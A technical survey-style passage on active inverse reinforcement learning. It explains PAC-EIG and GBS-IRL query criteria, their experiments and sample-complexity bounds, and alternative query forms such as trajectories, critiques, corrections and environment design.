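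In the example, the losses relative to the two risky actions are 50 and 0 in one order, and 0 and 50 in the other. The question can now give the learner one bit of information, so it gets a high score.

Considering the loss in each state separately also matters. Suppose the learner is equally likely to start in either of two states. It is certain that its policy makes a mistake that loses 10 units of reward in exactly one of them, but not which one. The expected regret is 5 either way, so an answer would again give no information about total regret. But the loss in each state is still uncertain, so an answer about either one would help to locate the mistake.

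PAC-EIG calculates these losses for a policy that takes, in each state, the action most likely to be best. This differs from planning with the mean reward. The safe action in the example is never the best one, so this policy would take a risky action, and its regret would be either 0 or 150. Information about total regret would then be positive, so the example is a problem only when the learner plans with the mean reward. The example with two states is a problem for both policies.

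The learner uses the most-likely-best policy only to choose questions. Acting on it could be reckless, since here that would mean accepting an even chance of −100. The policy has a reasonable chance of being right in any given state, but as long as no PAC policy exists, it also has some chance of being seriously wrong in at least one state. The demonstrator would tend to act differently in that state depending on whether the policy is right or seriously wrong there, so the answer is informative. The theorems in the next section rely on this contrast.

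### Three levels of mistake

The learner doesn't need to know the exact size of every loss. If ε is the tolerance for total regret, PAC-EIG sorts each loss into one of three levels:

- correct, if L(s, a) = 0
- approximately correct, if L(s, a) is above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε
- not correct, if L(s, a) is (1 − γ)ε or more

The limit for a single action is stricter than ε because small losses add up. Losing x at every step forever gives a total discounted loss of x / (1 − γ), which is 10x when γ = 0.9. A policy that loses less than (1 − γ)ε at every step therefore has a total regret below ε.

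The levels for all the states and actions form a pattern, E. A question's score is its expected information gain about all of E, so the score can include information about mistakes in states other than the one asked about.

To estimate the score of a starting state s₀, the learner does the following:

1. It takes M samples of the optimal action values from the posterior. Bayesian IRL methods usually produce these anyway.
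2. For each sample, it compares the policy's action with every alternative in every state, and records the pattern of levels.
3. It simulates the demonstrator's answer under each sample.
4. It computes the probability of that answer twice, once averaged over the samples with the same pattern and once averaged over all M samples.
5. It takes the logarithm of the first average divided by the second, and averages the results.

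In symbols, if τᵢ is the answer simulated under sample i, and Eᵢ is that sample's pattern:

PAC-EIG(s₀) ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ [ log p(τᵢ | Eᵢ, s₀) − log p(τᵢ | s₀) ]

None of these steps repeats the inference. In the 2025 experiments, sampling the posterior took between five seconds and five minutes per round, and scoring the questions added negligible time.

The large number of possible patterns is a bigger difficulty. Even with only one level per state, an 8×8 grid has 3⁶⁴ patterns, about 3 × 10³⁰, but the learner had only 250 samples on that grid. If every sample has its own pattern, the first average in step 4 covers only one sample, and the calculation becomes an estimate of Reward-EIG. Bajgar and colleagues suggest comparing only the levels in states on or near the trajectory, because mistakes far away have little influence on the answer. Leaving out part of the pattern cannot add information,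 so this gives a lower bound on the full score.

### Scores in the four-state example

Episodes in the example end after one choice, so a tolerance of 3 applies directly to each action. The most-likely-best policy takes action 1 in Margin, Split and Hazard. The table also shows a two-level version, which counts any loss below the tolerance as acceptable. Scores are in bits.

| State | Loss from action 1 under A, B, C | Level under A, B, C | Score with three levels | Score with two levels |
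|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0, 2, 0 | correct, approximately correct, correct | **0.46** | 0.04 |
| Hazard | 0, 0, 8 | correct, correct, not correct | 0.17 | **0.17** |
| Margin | 0, 0, 0 | correct in all three | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Tie | 0, 0, 0 | correct in all three | 0 | 0 |

With three levels, the learner asks about Split. Each candidate reward has a different pattern of mistakes: A has none, B has a small one in Split and C has a serious one in Hazard. Learning the pattern is therefore the same as learning the reward, so all four scores equal those of Reward-EIG. Margin still scores 0.06, although the choice there is settled, because an answer there is weak evidence about the mistakes in Split and Hazard.

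With two levels, A and B have the same pattern because the possible loss of 2 in Split is within the tolerance. So the learner only needs to find out whether C is the true reward, and an answer about Hazard gives the best evidence.

A learner that only has to stay within the tolerance could stop without asking anything. If it takes action 2 in Hazard and action 1 in Margin and Split, it can lose at most 1 in Hazard and 2 in Split, whichever candidate is true. The scores are above zero because PAC-EIG evaluates a different policy, the one most likely to be best. The learner therefore needs to check separately whether any policy already meets the PAC condition.

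### What the third level is for

Two levels seem to fit the PAC goal better, since they separate acceptable losses from unacceptable ones. The middle level is for losses near the tolerance, because those just below it are hard to tell from those just above it. For example, if the tolerance is 3 and β = 1, the demonstrator takes the alternative with probability 0.948 when it is better than the learner's action by 2.9, and with probability 0.957 when it is better by 3.1. A single answer therefore barely distinguishes the two cases.

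With two levels, the loss of 2.9 would be in the same group as cases where the learner's action is best. The demonstrator's behaviour in the acceptable group would then look more like its behaviour in the unacceptable group, so an answer would reveal less about which group the true reward is in. The proof uses the contrast between an action that is best and one that is worse by at least the tolerance, and a separate middle level preserves that contrast. Bajgar and colleagues think a weaker guarantee could be proved with two levels. The conference version of their paper defines three levels but describes them as binary in parts of its proof, and a later version bases the guarantee on three.

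The drawback of the third level is that the learner may ask about mistakes it would accept, as it does in Split. The third level also affects the example from the previous section, in which a choice between +2 and −2 leads to a choice between +10 and −10. Bajgar and colleagues write that a learner using PAC-EIG would ask about the larger choice if the tolerance were high enough, and would be indifferent if it were low. That is true with two levels, but with three, a wrong action in the smaller choice is still "approximately correct" instead of "correct", however high the tolerance. If one answer reveals the better action, asking about either choice therefore provides one bit, and the learner is indifferent at any tolerance.

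### Weighting by how often states are visited

The basic version of PAC-EIG is designed to avoid mistakes in every state. This is useful if the learner might start anywhere, but it can waste questions if the learner's policy never reaches most states.

Bajgar and colleagues therefore define a version that weights each state by how often the learner's policy visits it:

ν(s) = expected value of Σ γᵗ × [1 if the policy is in state s at step t, otherwise 0]

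For an action query in state s, the score is ν(s) times the information the answer gives about mistakes in s alone. For a trajectory query, the learner weights each step's contribution in the same way. It uses these weights because a policy's total regret is the sum over all states of ν(s) times the immediate regret in s.

In the example with the two choices, if the learner is equally likely to start at either one, the smaller choice has a weight of 0.5 and the larger has 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, because every run that starts at the smaller choice also reaches the larger. With these weights, the learner asks about the larger choice, even with three levels.

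In the four-state example, if the learner is equally likely to meet each state, the weights are equal and Split still comes first. Margin's score falls to 0 because the weighted version doesn't count what an answer reveals about other states. If the learner met Hazard more than about 2.7 times as often as Split, it would ask about Hazard first.

The weights depend on the learner's current policy, which may be wrong. A state on the best route can have a weight near 0 because the learner currently takes another route. The learner can often discover this mistake by asking where the routes divide, since the demonstrator's action there reflects the value of everything that follows. Once the policy changes, the states along the new route gain weight.

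### Experiments on random grids

Bajgar and colleagues tested the criteria on 10×10 and 8×8 grids, using 16 random instances of each size. The squares' rewards were drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on 0, and most fell between −10 and 10. The learner knew this distribution and the true β, and started with no demonstrations. The demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and a random action replaced the intended one 10% of the time. The discount rate was 0.9, and the limit on the loss from a single action was 0.01, which corresponds to a total regret of 0.1.

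The comparison for action queries included random querying, predicted-action entropy, binned policy entropy, ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG. The researchers measured the entropy of the reward posterior and the regret of the learner's policy. Some random grids are harder than others, so they divided the regret on each grid by the average regret of all the methods on that grid over the first 32 steps.

The 10×10 grids had only two possible starting squares, and β was 4. This setup tested whether each method could recognise which parts of the grid mattered. By query 50, PAC-EIG had reached zero true regret and found a policy whose regret was below 0.1 with posterior probability of at least 90%. ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG both had higher regret, although they learned the reward about equally well.

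On the 8×8 grids, where the learner could start in any square and β was 2, PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG both led to lower regret and lower posterior entropy than random querying and the two entropy criteria, while ActiveVaR roughly matched them. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG did about equally well on both measures. Bajgar and colleagues infer that learning about the reward and learning about regret are closely related when every square can be a starting point. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG may also have performed similarly because most samples had patterns of their own, which would have made their scores nearly the same, but this is conjecture.

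The researchers also ran trajectory queries of up to five steps on the 8×8 grids, comparing their criteria with random querying and predicted-action entropy but not with ActiveVaR. Bajgar and colleagues left PAC-EIG out of their 2026 Lunar Lander test, so its experimental support comes from grids of at most 100 squares.

### Why active querying helped despite independent rewards

In 2009, Lopes and colleagues found no apparent advantage for active querying on a 10×10 grid with independent rewards. They concluded that no criterion could offer more than a mild advantage over random querying in such a grid. The 2025 grids also had independent rewards, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

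| | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0 to 1 | mostly −10 to 10 |
| Actions | four directions | four directions or stay, with 10% random actions |
| Squares that end the episode | none mentioned | about a fifth |
| Criterion | binned policy entropy | several, including binned policy entropy |
| Samples of the reward | 40, near one well-fitting reward | 250 or 500, from the whole posterior |
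| Questions per round | 2 | 1 |
| Measure of success | difference from the target policy | regret |
| Number of trials | 50 | 16 |

The restricted starting squares may help to explain why PAC-EIG outperformed Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR on the 10×10 grids but not on the 8×8 grids, though the two sets of grids also differed in size and β. Bajgar and colleagues argue generally that irrelevant states favour active querying. If an n×n grid contains a fixed number of useful squares, the number of random questions needed to reach them all grows in proportion to n², while a learner that can identify the useful squares needs the same number of questions whatever the grid's size. This argument can't explain the 8×8 results, because every square there was a possible starting point.

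Noise could matter because a noisy demonstrator has to answer several times in some states, and an active learner can choose which ones. With a perfect demonstrator, one answer per state is enough to learn the best policy, so random querying wastes questions only by repeating states or asking where the answer is already clear. However, the demonstrator on the 8×8 grids was noisy only in close decisions. At β = 2, it chooses the better of two actions 99.8% of the time when that action is better by 3, but only 60% of the time when it is better by 0.2. Mistakes in close decisions lose little reward, so noise alone probably doesn't account for much of the difference in regret.

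The squares that end the episode may have made some questions more useful than others. Each square had a 10% chance of being one of these, and the tenth of squares with the highest rewards all were. A high-reward square that ends the episode can affect the best action in many squares around it, like the single hidden goal in the 2009 test where active querying did well. High-reward squares where the demonstrator could stay indefinitely may have had a similar effect. If random querying could select squares that end the episode, it would have wasted about a fifth of its questions on them.

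The criterion and the inference probably contributed too, since binned policy entropy also did worse than the information-gain criteria on the 2025 grids, and the 2009 learner estimated its uncertainty only roughly. The measure of success may also have favoured active querying, because regret gives little weight to harmless errors, while a direct comparison of policies can count them. These explanations for the 8×8 results are conjecture, since neither experiment changed one feature at a time.

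## How many queries are provably enough

For two query criteria, researchers have proved upper limits on how many questions a learner needs, which experiments on a few kinds of grid can't establish for other tasks. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) proves a limit for a method called GBS-IRL, and Bajgar and colleagues proved one for PAC-EIG. Both limits hold even when the demonstrator makes mistakes, and both proofs show that each answer removes at least a certain amount of uncertainty. In typical examples, the limit is about a hundred answers for GBS-IRL and several trillion for PAC-EIG.

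### Binary search through a list of rewards

GBS-IRL applies binary search, in which each answer halves the remaining possibilities, to a finite list of candidate rewards. The learner first solves the MDP for each candidate and records the best action in every state. After that it treats each candidate as a classifier, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and ignores the sizes of the rewards. It then repeats these steps:

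1. In each state, it adds up the posterior probability behind each action, counting every candidate for which that action is best.
2. It asks about the state where the leading action has the smallest total.
3. It multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by p̂, and of every other candidate by q̂, then rescales. Here p̂ is the assumed probability that the demonstrator takes the best action, and q̂ is the assumed probability of each wrong one.

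In the four-state example, the leading action has a total of 1 in Margin, 0.9 in Hazard and 0.6 in Split, so the learner asks about Split. It would ask about Split no matter how large the possible loss in Hazard was.

Step 2 has one exception. Two states are neighbours if at most one candidate has different best actions in them. If two neighbours have different leading actions, and both totals are above the minimum, the learner asks about one of the two states at random.

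### The bound and its conditions

Melo and Lopes proved that the most probable candidate is the true one with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of answers t satisfies

t ≥ (1/λ) log(|H|/δ)

where |H| is the number of candidates and the logarithm is natural. The result has four main conditions:

- The list is finite and includes the true reward.
- Every candidate has exactly one best action in each state, which rules out states like Tie.
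- The learner assumes a higher error rate than the demonstrator's true one. (A later section covers what happens when it assumes a lower one.)
- A chain of neighbours connects any two states.

The number λ measures how fast the learner is sure to progress. If p and q are the true probabilities of the best action and of each wrong action, then

λ = κ × min{(1 − c)/2, 1/4}

κ = p(p̂ − q̂)/p̂ − q(p̂ − q̂)/q̂

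If these probabilities vary between states, κ is set to its lowest value across states. The coherence c describes how well the available states can divide the candidates. When c = 0.5, for each action there is a mix of states in which no candidate favours that action more than 75% of the time. If a candidate favours the same action in every state, c equals 1 and the bound is infinite. This happens in the four-state example, where action 1 is best in every state under reward A.

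The line world from 2009 meets the conditions if the list has one candidate for each of the 16 gaps where the demonstrator might switch direction. Adjacent states are neighbours, because only the candidate that switches between them treats them differently. A mix of the two end states gives c = 0, since every candidate steps right at one end and left at the other. With an almost perfect demonstrator and δ = 0.05, the bound is 24 answers, though four were enough in the experiment.

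Now suppose a demonstrator has four actions to choose from, and takes the best one with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.03. The learner assumes 0.85 and 0.05, so

κ = 0.91 × 0.80/0.85 − 0.03 × 0.80/0.05 = 0.376

If the coherence is at most 0.5, λ is at least 0.376 × 0.25 = 0.094. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, log(1,000/0.05) is 9.90, and the learner needs at most 106 answers. Because the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, it rises to just 179 for a million candidates.

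The proof tracks the odds against the true reward, which are the total probability of the wrong candidates divided by the probability of the true one. Each answer reduces these odds by at least a fraction λ on average. The odds start at roughly |H| if all candidates are equally likely, and the learner can choose wrongly only if the odds are still above 1. If the true reward starts with a probability of only a tenth of 1/|H|, the learner in the example needs about 24 more answers.

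The bound fails when the learner uses the exact error rate, because the average odds against the true reward then never fall and κ is 0. The odds fall in most runs, but a few runs with many mistakes raise them enough to offset this. Assuming a higher error rate limits the effect of those runs. In the example, the bound is lowest, at 65 answers, when the learner assumes a probability of about 0.65 for the best action. A learner with the correct error rate can still work well, but this proof doesn't cover it.

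The neighbour condition is harder to meet, and it fails if the list includes every possible policy. Melo and Lopes conclude that active querying could offer only a negligible improvement in that case, which matches the 2009 result for independent rewards. Without the condition, their guarantee holds only while some state still divides the candidates well. They also note that asking whether a particular action is optimal, instead of which action is, would make the task a yes-or-no problem with stronger existing guarantees, even when several actions are equally good.

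### Experiments with GBS-IRL

Melo and Lopes gave the learner 500 random candidate rewards, always including the true one, and ran 200 trials of 100 questions in each environment. The simulated demonstrator took an optimal action 90% of the time. The learner was given this exact rate and some states had several optimal actions, so the main theorem doesn't apply to these tests.

In random MDPs with 10 states, the researchers compared GBS-IRL with Expected Myopic Gain and with imitation query-by-committee, which queries the demonstrator in states where the candidates' best actions have the highest entropy. GBS-IRL matched the demonstrator's policy slightly more often than the others, but the differences had little effect on regret. Expected Myopic Gain took many times longer to compute, so they left it out of the larger tests. With 50 or 100 states, query-by-committee performed worse as the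 number of actions grew, while GBS-IRL was less affected.

The two methods performed very similarly in three larger environments: a 400-state puddle world, a 900-state maze with rooms that trap the learner, and a 16,875-state driving task. GBS-IRL identified the true reward after about 10 answers in the driving task and 20 in the maze. Even with a perfect demonstrator, identifying one of 500 candidates from answers with five options can take four questions, so 10 is a good result. But these tests didn't include random querying, so they don't show how much of the speed came from choosing the questions.

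In another test, the learner asked for a state's reward instead of its best action. When only the goal had a reward, most answers were 0 and learning was slow, although choosing which states to ask about helped somewhat. After potential shaping spread information about the goal across the grid, the learner learned very quickly even from random questions.

### Why PAC-EIG cannot stall

Rewards usually vary continuously, so a finite list drawn from the prior will probably not contain the true reward. The limit that Bajgar and colleagues proved for PAC-EIG in 2025 doesn't require such a list and holds for any prior, as long as the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows β. The proof is easiest to follow with the numbers from the 10×10 world, which has 5 actions, β = 4 and a discount rate of 0.9. The aim is a PAC policy with ε = δ = 0.1.

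**At least one state has a non-negligible probability of a mistake.** While no PAC policy exists, the learner's policy has a regret of at least 0.1 with probability above 0.1. When regret is that high, at least one action must lose 0.01 or more, because smaller losses at every step would add up to less than 0.1. This mistake may occur in different states under different rewards, but there are only 100 states, so at least one state has a probability of at least 0.1/100 = 0.001 of such a mistake.

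**Asking there gives a minimum amount of information.** PAC-EIG evaluates the action most likely to be best, which is best with a probability of at least 1/5. One of the four alternatives must also have a probability of at least 0.001/4 = 0.00025 of being better by 0.01 or more. If the learner's action is best, the demonstrator takes it at least as often as that alternative. If the alternative is better by 0.01, the demonstrator takes it at least e^0.04 ≈ 1.04 times as often as the learner's action. The answer is therefore weak evidence about which case is true, and its expected information is at least

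δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. In the 10×10 world this is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

**The total uncertainty is finite.** In each of the 100 states, the learner's policy could take any of 5 actions, and PAC-EIG compares each with 4 alternatives. That makes 2,000 comparisons with three possible levels each, so their combined entropy is at most 2,000 × log 3 ≈ 2,197 nats. The answers can't remove more uncertainty than there is. The expected number of queries before a PAC policy exists is therefore at most 2,197 divided by the minimum information, or in general

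4 log(3) |S|²|A|³(|A| − 1)⁴ / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

For the 10×10 world, this is about 9 × 10¹² queries. At one answer per second, they would take around 290,000 years.

### Nine trillion queries and fifty

In the experiment, the learner had a PAC policy with these values of ε and δ by query 50, but it used the weighted variant. The theorems cover the unweighted criterion, which did no better than Reward-EIG in the same experiment.

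Most of the gap comes from the proof. With a perfect demonstrator (infinite β), the formula still gives 14 billion queries, although 100 would be enough, one for each square. The proof assumes that every query provides the least possible information, even at the start, when answers usually provide far more. It also treats the 2,000 comparisons as independent, although 100 unknown rewards determine them all.

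Noise also accounts for part of the gap. At β = 4, a demonstrator choosing between two actions that differ in value by 0.01 picks the better one only 51% of the time, so identifying the better action would take several thousand answers. A proof that covers every prior has to allow for such close decisions, which were rare in the experiment because most rewards were between −10 and 10.

Bajgar and colleagues don't claim the bound is tight. They suggest that it could count only the states the learner can reach within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 here. That would help in a large environment, but on a 10×10 grid it would reduce the nine trillion only a little.

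Even so, the bound shows that PAC-EIG can't get permanently stuck the way predicted-action entropy did in the jail. Until a PAC policy exists, some question always has a score above zero, and the learner will reach such a policy after a finite expected number of answers. The bound also grows much more slowly than the number of possible policies. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 4 but squares the number of policies. For small tolerances, halving ε also multiplies the bound by about 4.

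This guarantee assumes that the learner computes the scores exactly. The learner in the experiment estimated them from 500 sampled rewards, and a mistake with a probability of 0.00025 would most likely not appear in any of them. The learner could then miss the one question that the proof relies on.

The 2013 GBS-IRL bound already allows noisy demonstrations, so the 2025 paper, which doesn't cite it, is too broad in describing its own result as the first theoretical guarantee for active IRL with such demonstrations. The 2013 bound does need stronger assumptions. Besides the finite list and the neighbour condition, it requires all wrong actions in a state to be equally likely, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator avoids bad mistakes more than small ones. With two actions, such a demonstrator can fit the 2013 noise model, but only if the better action is always better by some minimum amount.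 The 2025 result appears to be the first for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and an arbitrary prior, and the first of the two to guarantee low regret without requiring the learner to identify the whole policy.

### Perfect demonstrators in unknown environments

Most theoretical work on perfect demonstrators assumes the dynamics are unknown, so the learner must estimate them as well as the reward. The "samples" in these results are largely observations of how the environment responds to actions, so the bounds can't be compared directly with a number of queries to the demonstrator.

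*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed to find a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. The bound is proportional to n² log(nk) for n states and k actions. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that some problems need a number of samples proportional to at least n log n. In the 2021 paper, the learner already knows the optimal policy and observes only transitions. The paper's formula implies that with 100 states and 46 or fewer observed transitions, any method would fail at least half the time on the hardest problems.

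Other researchers estimate every reward that would make the demonstrator's policy optimal, which they call the feasible reward set. This avoids having to choose among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, analysed how errors in the estimated policy and dynamics affect these rewards. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when episodes last H steps, estimating the set to within ε takes a number of samples of at least the order of

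(H³|S||A|/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + |S|)

Here ε is the error in the rewards, not regret. For 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 5 billion, ignoring a constant factor. The division by ε² is there because the learner has to estimate the dynamics. If it already knew the dynamics, and the demonstrator always took the same action in a given state and time step, at most 1,000 answers would determine the set exactly.

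Their learner can test any action and consult the demonstrator in any state. They showed that sampling every action in every state equally often matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case, choosing samples more cleverly can't help much.

They also found that restricting the possible rewards can make errors in the estimated dynamics more serious. In one example, rewards depend only on the state, and the demonstrator's action leads to the better of two states slightly more than half the time. If the learner estimates this probability as slightly less than half, its feasible set will be far from the true one, however small the error in the estimate.

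Assuming that a learner can test any state is often unrealistic, since a robot usually has to travel to a place to find out what happens there. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) removed this assumption in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, AceIRL, plans routes through the environment and receives the demonstrator's recommended action in each state it visits. In the worst case, the upper bound on the number of samples it needs matches the one they derived for uniform sampling with unrestricted access to every state. The bound can be lower when the best actions are clearly better than the alternatives.

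In a simulated task with four paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to reach a set level of regret, compared with 17,800 for random exploration. A simpler version that headed for the most uncertain states needed 24,200. The full algorithm instead estimates how much each route will reduce the uncertainty that matters for plausible policies. On a small grid, all three performed about equally well. These methods also have trouble with large problems. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) note in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces, and they study environments with a linear structure instead.

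### Waiting for rare situations

Several recent bounds concern learners that receive demonstrations without choosing them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the squared error in the reward's parameters can't generally shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. At that rate, halving the error takes about four times as many trajectories. The paper's method achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in deterministic environments where the learner's model is correct.

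A learner that only watches must also wait for rare situations to come up. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that if each of the m states the demonstrator ever visits appears in at least a fraction p of trajectories, then (1/p) log(m/δ) trajectories are enough to see them all with probability 1 − δ. For 50 states, p = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this is 346 trajectories. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses a rare situation to prove a lower bound. Even with an optimal demonstrator, a learner that receives situations at random may fail because the informative one never comes up. A learner that can choose its questions doesn't have to wait. With a perfect demonstrator, it could cover the 50 states in the example above with 50 action queries.

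## Single actions, whole trajectories and critiques as queries

The number of queries reflects the demonstrator's effort only if every query takes about the same effort to answer. That is unlikely when the demonstrator answers one query with a single turn of the steering wheel and another with a minute of driving. The form of a query also affects how much the learner can find out from the answer.

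### What each answer adds to the likelihood

The learner can apply Bayes' rule to any form of query, as long as it has a formula for how likely each answer is under a candidate reward R.

| The learner asks for | The demonstrator provides | Probability of the answer under R |
|---|---|---|
| an action | action a in state s | P(a \| s, R) |
| a trajectory | a run of actions from a chosen start | the product of P(a \| s, R) over all the steps |
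| a critique | a good or bad mark for each part of a run | P(a \| s, R) for each action marked good, 1 − P(a \| s, R) for each marked bad |
| a comparison | the better of two runs | exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)) if the first is better |
| a trajectory in a changed environment | a run of actions under the new dynamics | the same product, with action values computed for the new dynamics |

In the fourth row, G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two runs. When a task is hard to demonstrate, the demonstrator can compare two runs instead, although each choice provides at most one bit of information.

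### One trajectory or several single actions

In their 2024 experiments, Bajgar and colleagues used information gain to choose both trajectory queries and action queries. The learner learned more from one trajectory than from one action. But the trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner learned more from that many separately chosen action queries than from one trajectory. With a trajectory query, the learner chooses only the starting state. The demonstrator's actions and the environment's dynamics determine the later states, some of which may reveal little about the reward.

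The four-state example shows both effects if we now assume that a run passes through all four states in turn, whichever actions the demonstrator takes. One trajectory then provides 0.65 bits about the reward on average, while the best single action, in Split, provides 0.46. Four single actions, two in Split and two in Hazard, provide 0.95 bits, more than the trajectory, because the learner asks for none in Tie or Margin.

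On the 6×6 grid with mud, water and lava, the learner gained almost as much information from one action as from a whole trajectory. Most of the information came from decisions in a few squares, so the learner could ask about one of those squares directly. Similarly, a run through Split and three copies of Tie would provide the same 0.46 bits as one question about Split.

In these grids, a trajectory was worth between one and nine well-chosen actions, so the better choice depends on how much effort each takes. Bajgar and colleagues argue that in driving, where actions follow each other very quickly, it is more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label unrelated snapshots. If the simulator records ten actions a second, a minute of driving provides 600. To label a snapshot, the driver would first have to work out the car's speed and what the other cars were doing. At 15 seconds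 each, 600 snapshots would take two and a half hours. Few drivers would agree to do this, although the snapshots would probably teach the learner more than the minute of driving, since consecutive actions in a drive are often nearly the same.

### Marking good and bad behaviour

A critique query also shows actions in context, but the learner produces the behaviour and the person only judges it. In Cui and Niekum's ARC (*Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, 2018), the person cuts a run into segments and marks each one. The person doesn't need to know how to control the robot, or even be nearby. For example, a robot in difficulty could contact a remote call centre.

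ARC learns from both good and bad marks, but a good mark usually reveals more because most actions available in a state are not optimal. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.85 under one candidate reward and 0.05 under another. A good mark multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by 17, while a bad mark multiplies the odds in favour of the second by only about 6.

To choose a run, the learner does the following:

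1. It samples rewards from the reward posterior and generates a run from the optimal policy for each sample.
2. For each action in a run, it predicts the probabilities of a good mark and a bad mark.
3. It uses those probabilities to compute the expected information gain from marking the action.
4. It assumes that the person will give the expected mark, adds that mark to the data, and moves on to the next action.
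5. It adds up the gains along the run, multiplying by 0.9 for each further step because later gains depend on more assumed marks.
6. It shows the person the run with the highest total.

Generating runs from sampled rewards keeps the number of candidates manageable, since four actions allow 65,536 possible sequences of eight steps. It also makes each run easier to judge, because all its actions serve one goal. A run built by choosing the most informative action at every step might go back and forth between two squares.

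Cui and Niekum illustrate the scoring of single actions on a 5×5 grid with five types of square. After two demonstrations, the learner's policy loss was 60%. It then asked about four actions, one at a time, and the loss fell to 32%, 28%, 24% and 0%. The second question reduced the estimated entropy, which measures uncertainty about the reward, from 232 to 160 but lowered the loss by only four percentage points. The fourth reduced the entropy only from 152 to 150 but removed the remaining loss. This is one small example, but it fits the earlier objection that information about the reward need not improve decisions.

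The main test used 100 random 8×8 grids for each number of features, which ranged from 8 to 48. In each round, ARC showed one eight-step run to a simulated person who always marked it correctly. A second learner used binned policy entropy to choose eight states and received an optimal action in each. With 48 features, ARC did much better than showing random runs and slowly caught up with the learner that received eight actions. After 12 rounds the two had very similar losses, and ARC was slightly ahead on the grids with fewer features.

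ARC did best when Cui and Niekum compared the methods by effort. They counted one cut as the same effort as demonstrating one action, and an eight-step run needed about two cuts on average. That count leaves out the effort of watching the run. But the losses after 12 rounds were similar, so ARC would still save effort if critiquing an eight-step run were easier than demonstrating eight separate actions.

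In the second test, a simulated robot learned where to place an object relative to two others on a table. Across 100 trials for each of four true rewards, ARC had lower policy loss and less uncertainty about the reward than both alternatives after five rounds. One of the four rewards made several actions equally good in some states. The simulated demonstrator showed only one of these actions, so the learner could wrongly infer that the others were worse, whereas a critique could mark each of them as good.

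ARC's formula doesn't describe such ties exactly. If two actions are equally good and the rest are much worse, each of the two has a probability of about 0.5. The formula therefore predicts a bad mark half the time, although a careful person would mark both actions good. The learner can still infer the tie once both are marked good, because the product of their probabilities is highest when the probabilities are equal.

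### Correcting the learner's behaviour

A person can also change the behaviour that the learner shows. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a robot that carries coffee across a room and is uncertain whether its user minds it passing over a laptop or a table. The robot shows the route it estimates is best, and the user pushes it towards the route they want. The correction only has to improve the route, which may be easier than demonstrating a good one.

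The robot represents the user's preferences as a list of feature weights θ, with an estimate of each weight and a measure of its uncertainty. After a correction it updates the estimate:

new θ = old θ + K × (features of the corrected route − features of the route shown)

The matrix K makes the weights change more where the robot is less sure of them. The robot can predict how much uncertainty will remain after a correction without knowing what the correction will be, so it can choose in advance the starting position and layout that should leave the least. If the laptop is far from the route, for instance, small corrections don't change the distance in a way that matters, and the robot learns nothing about the laptop.

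In simulations with 48 layouts, robots that tracked their uncertainty learned faster than one that kept only its best estimate. Choosing the layout helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one preference but little information about the other. The simulated user moved only one point of the route at a time, which violated the method's assumptions about noise, but Losey and O'Malley did not test the method with people.

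### Changing the environment

ActiveVaR's choice of table layouts and the choice of layouts for corrections are small cases of a more general query, in which the learner changes the environment and asks for a demonstration there. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment by regret. For each one, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under the reward posterior. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest regret is highest:

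chosen environment = arg max over T of [ min over π of the expected regret of π under dynamics T ]

This is the environment where the learner expects its best plan to fall furthest short of optimal. An environment with no route to any goal scores close to zero, because all policies do about equally well there. If every environment scores zero, the posterior mean reward produces an optimal policy in all of them.

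An example is a maze with three goals and some lava, where the learner can move the obstacles. If the maze never changes, the demonstrator always goes to the nearest goal, so the learner can't find the other two, however many demonstrations it sees. When the learner chose the mazes and saw two demonstrations in each, it found all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some had no solution.

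For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues used a faster approximation that estimates one reward from each environment and treats these estimates as equally likely. They changed the walls of a continuous maze and the bodies or gravity of three simulated robots, then tested the learned rewards in environments the learner had not seen. Each learner received 50 demonstrations. In the table, a score of 100 matches the demonstrator's performance and 0 matches a random policy's.

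| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | **71** | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | **69** | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | **56** | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | **40** | 16 |

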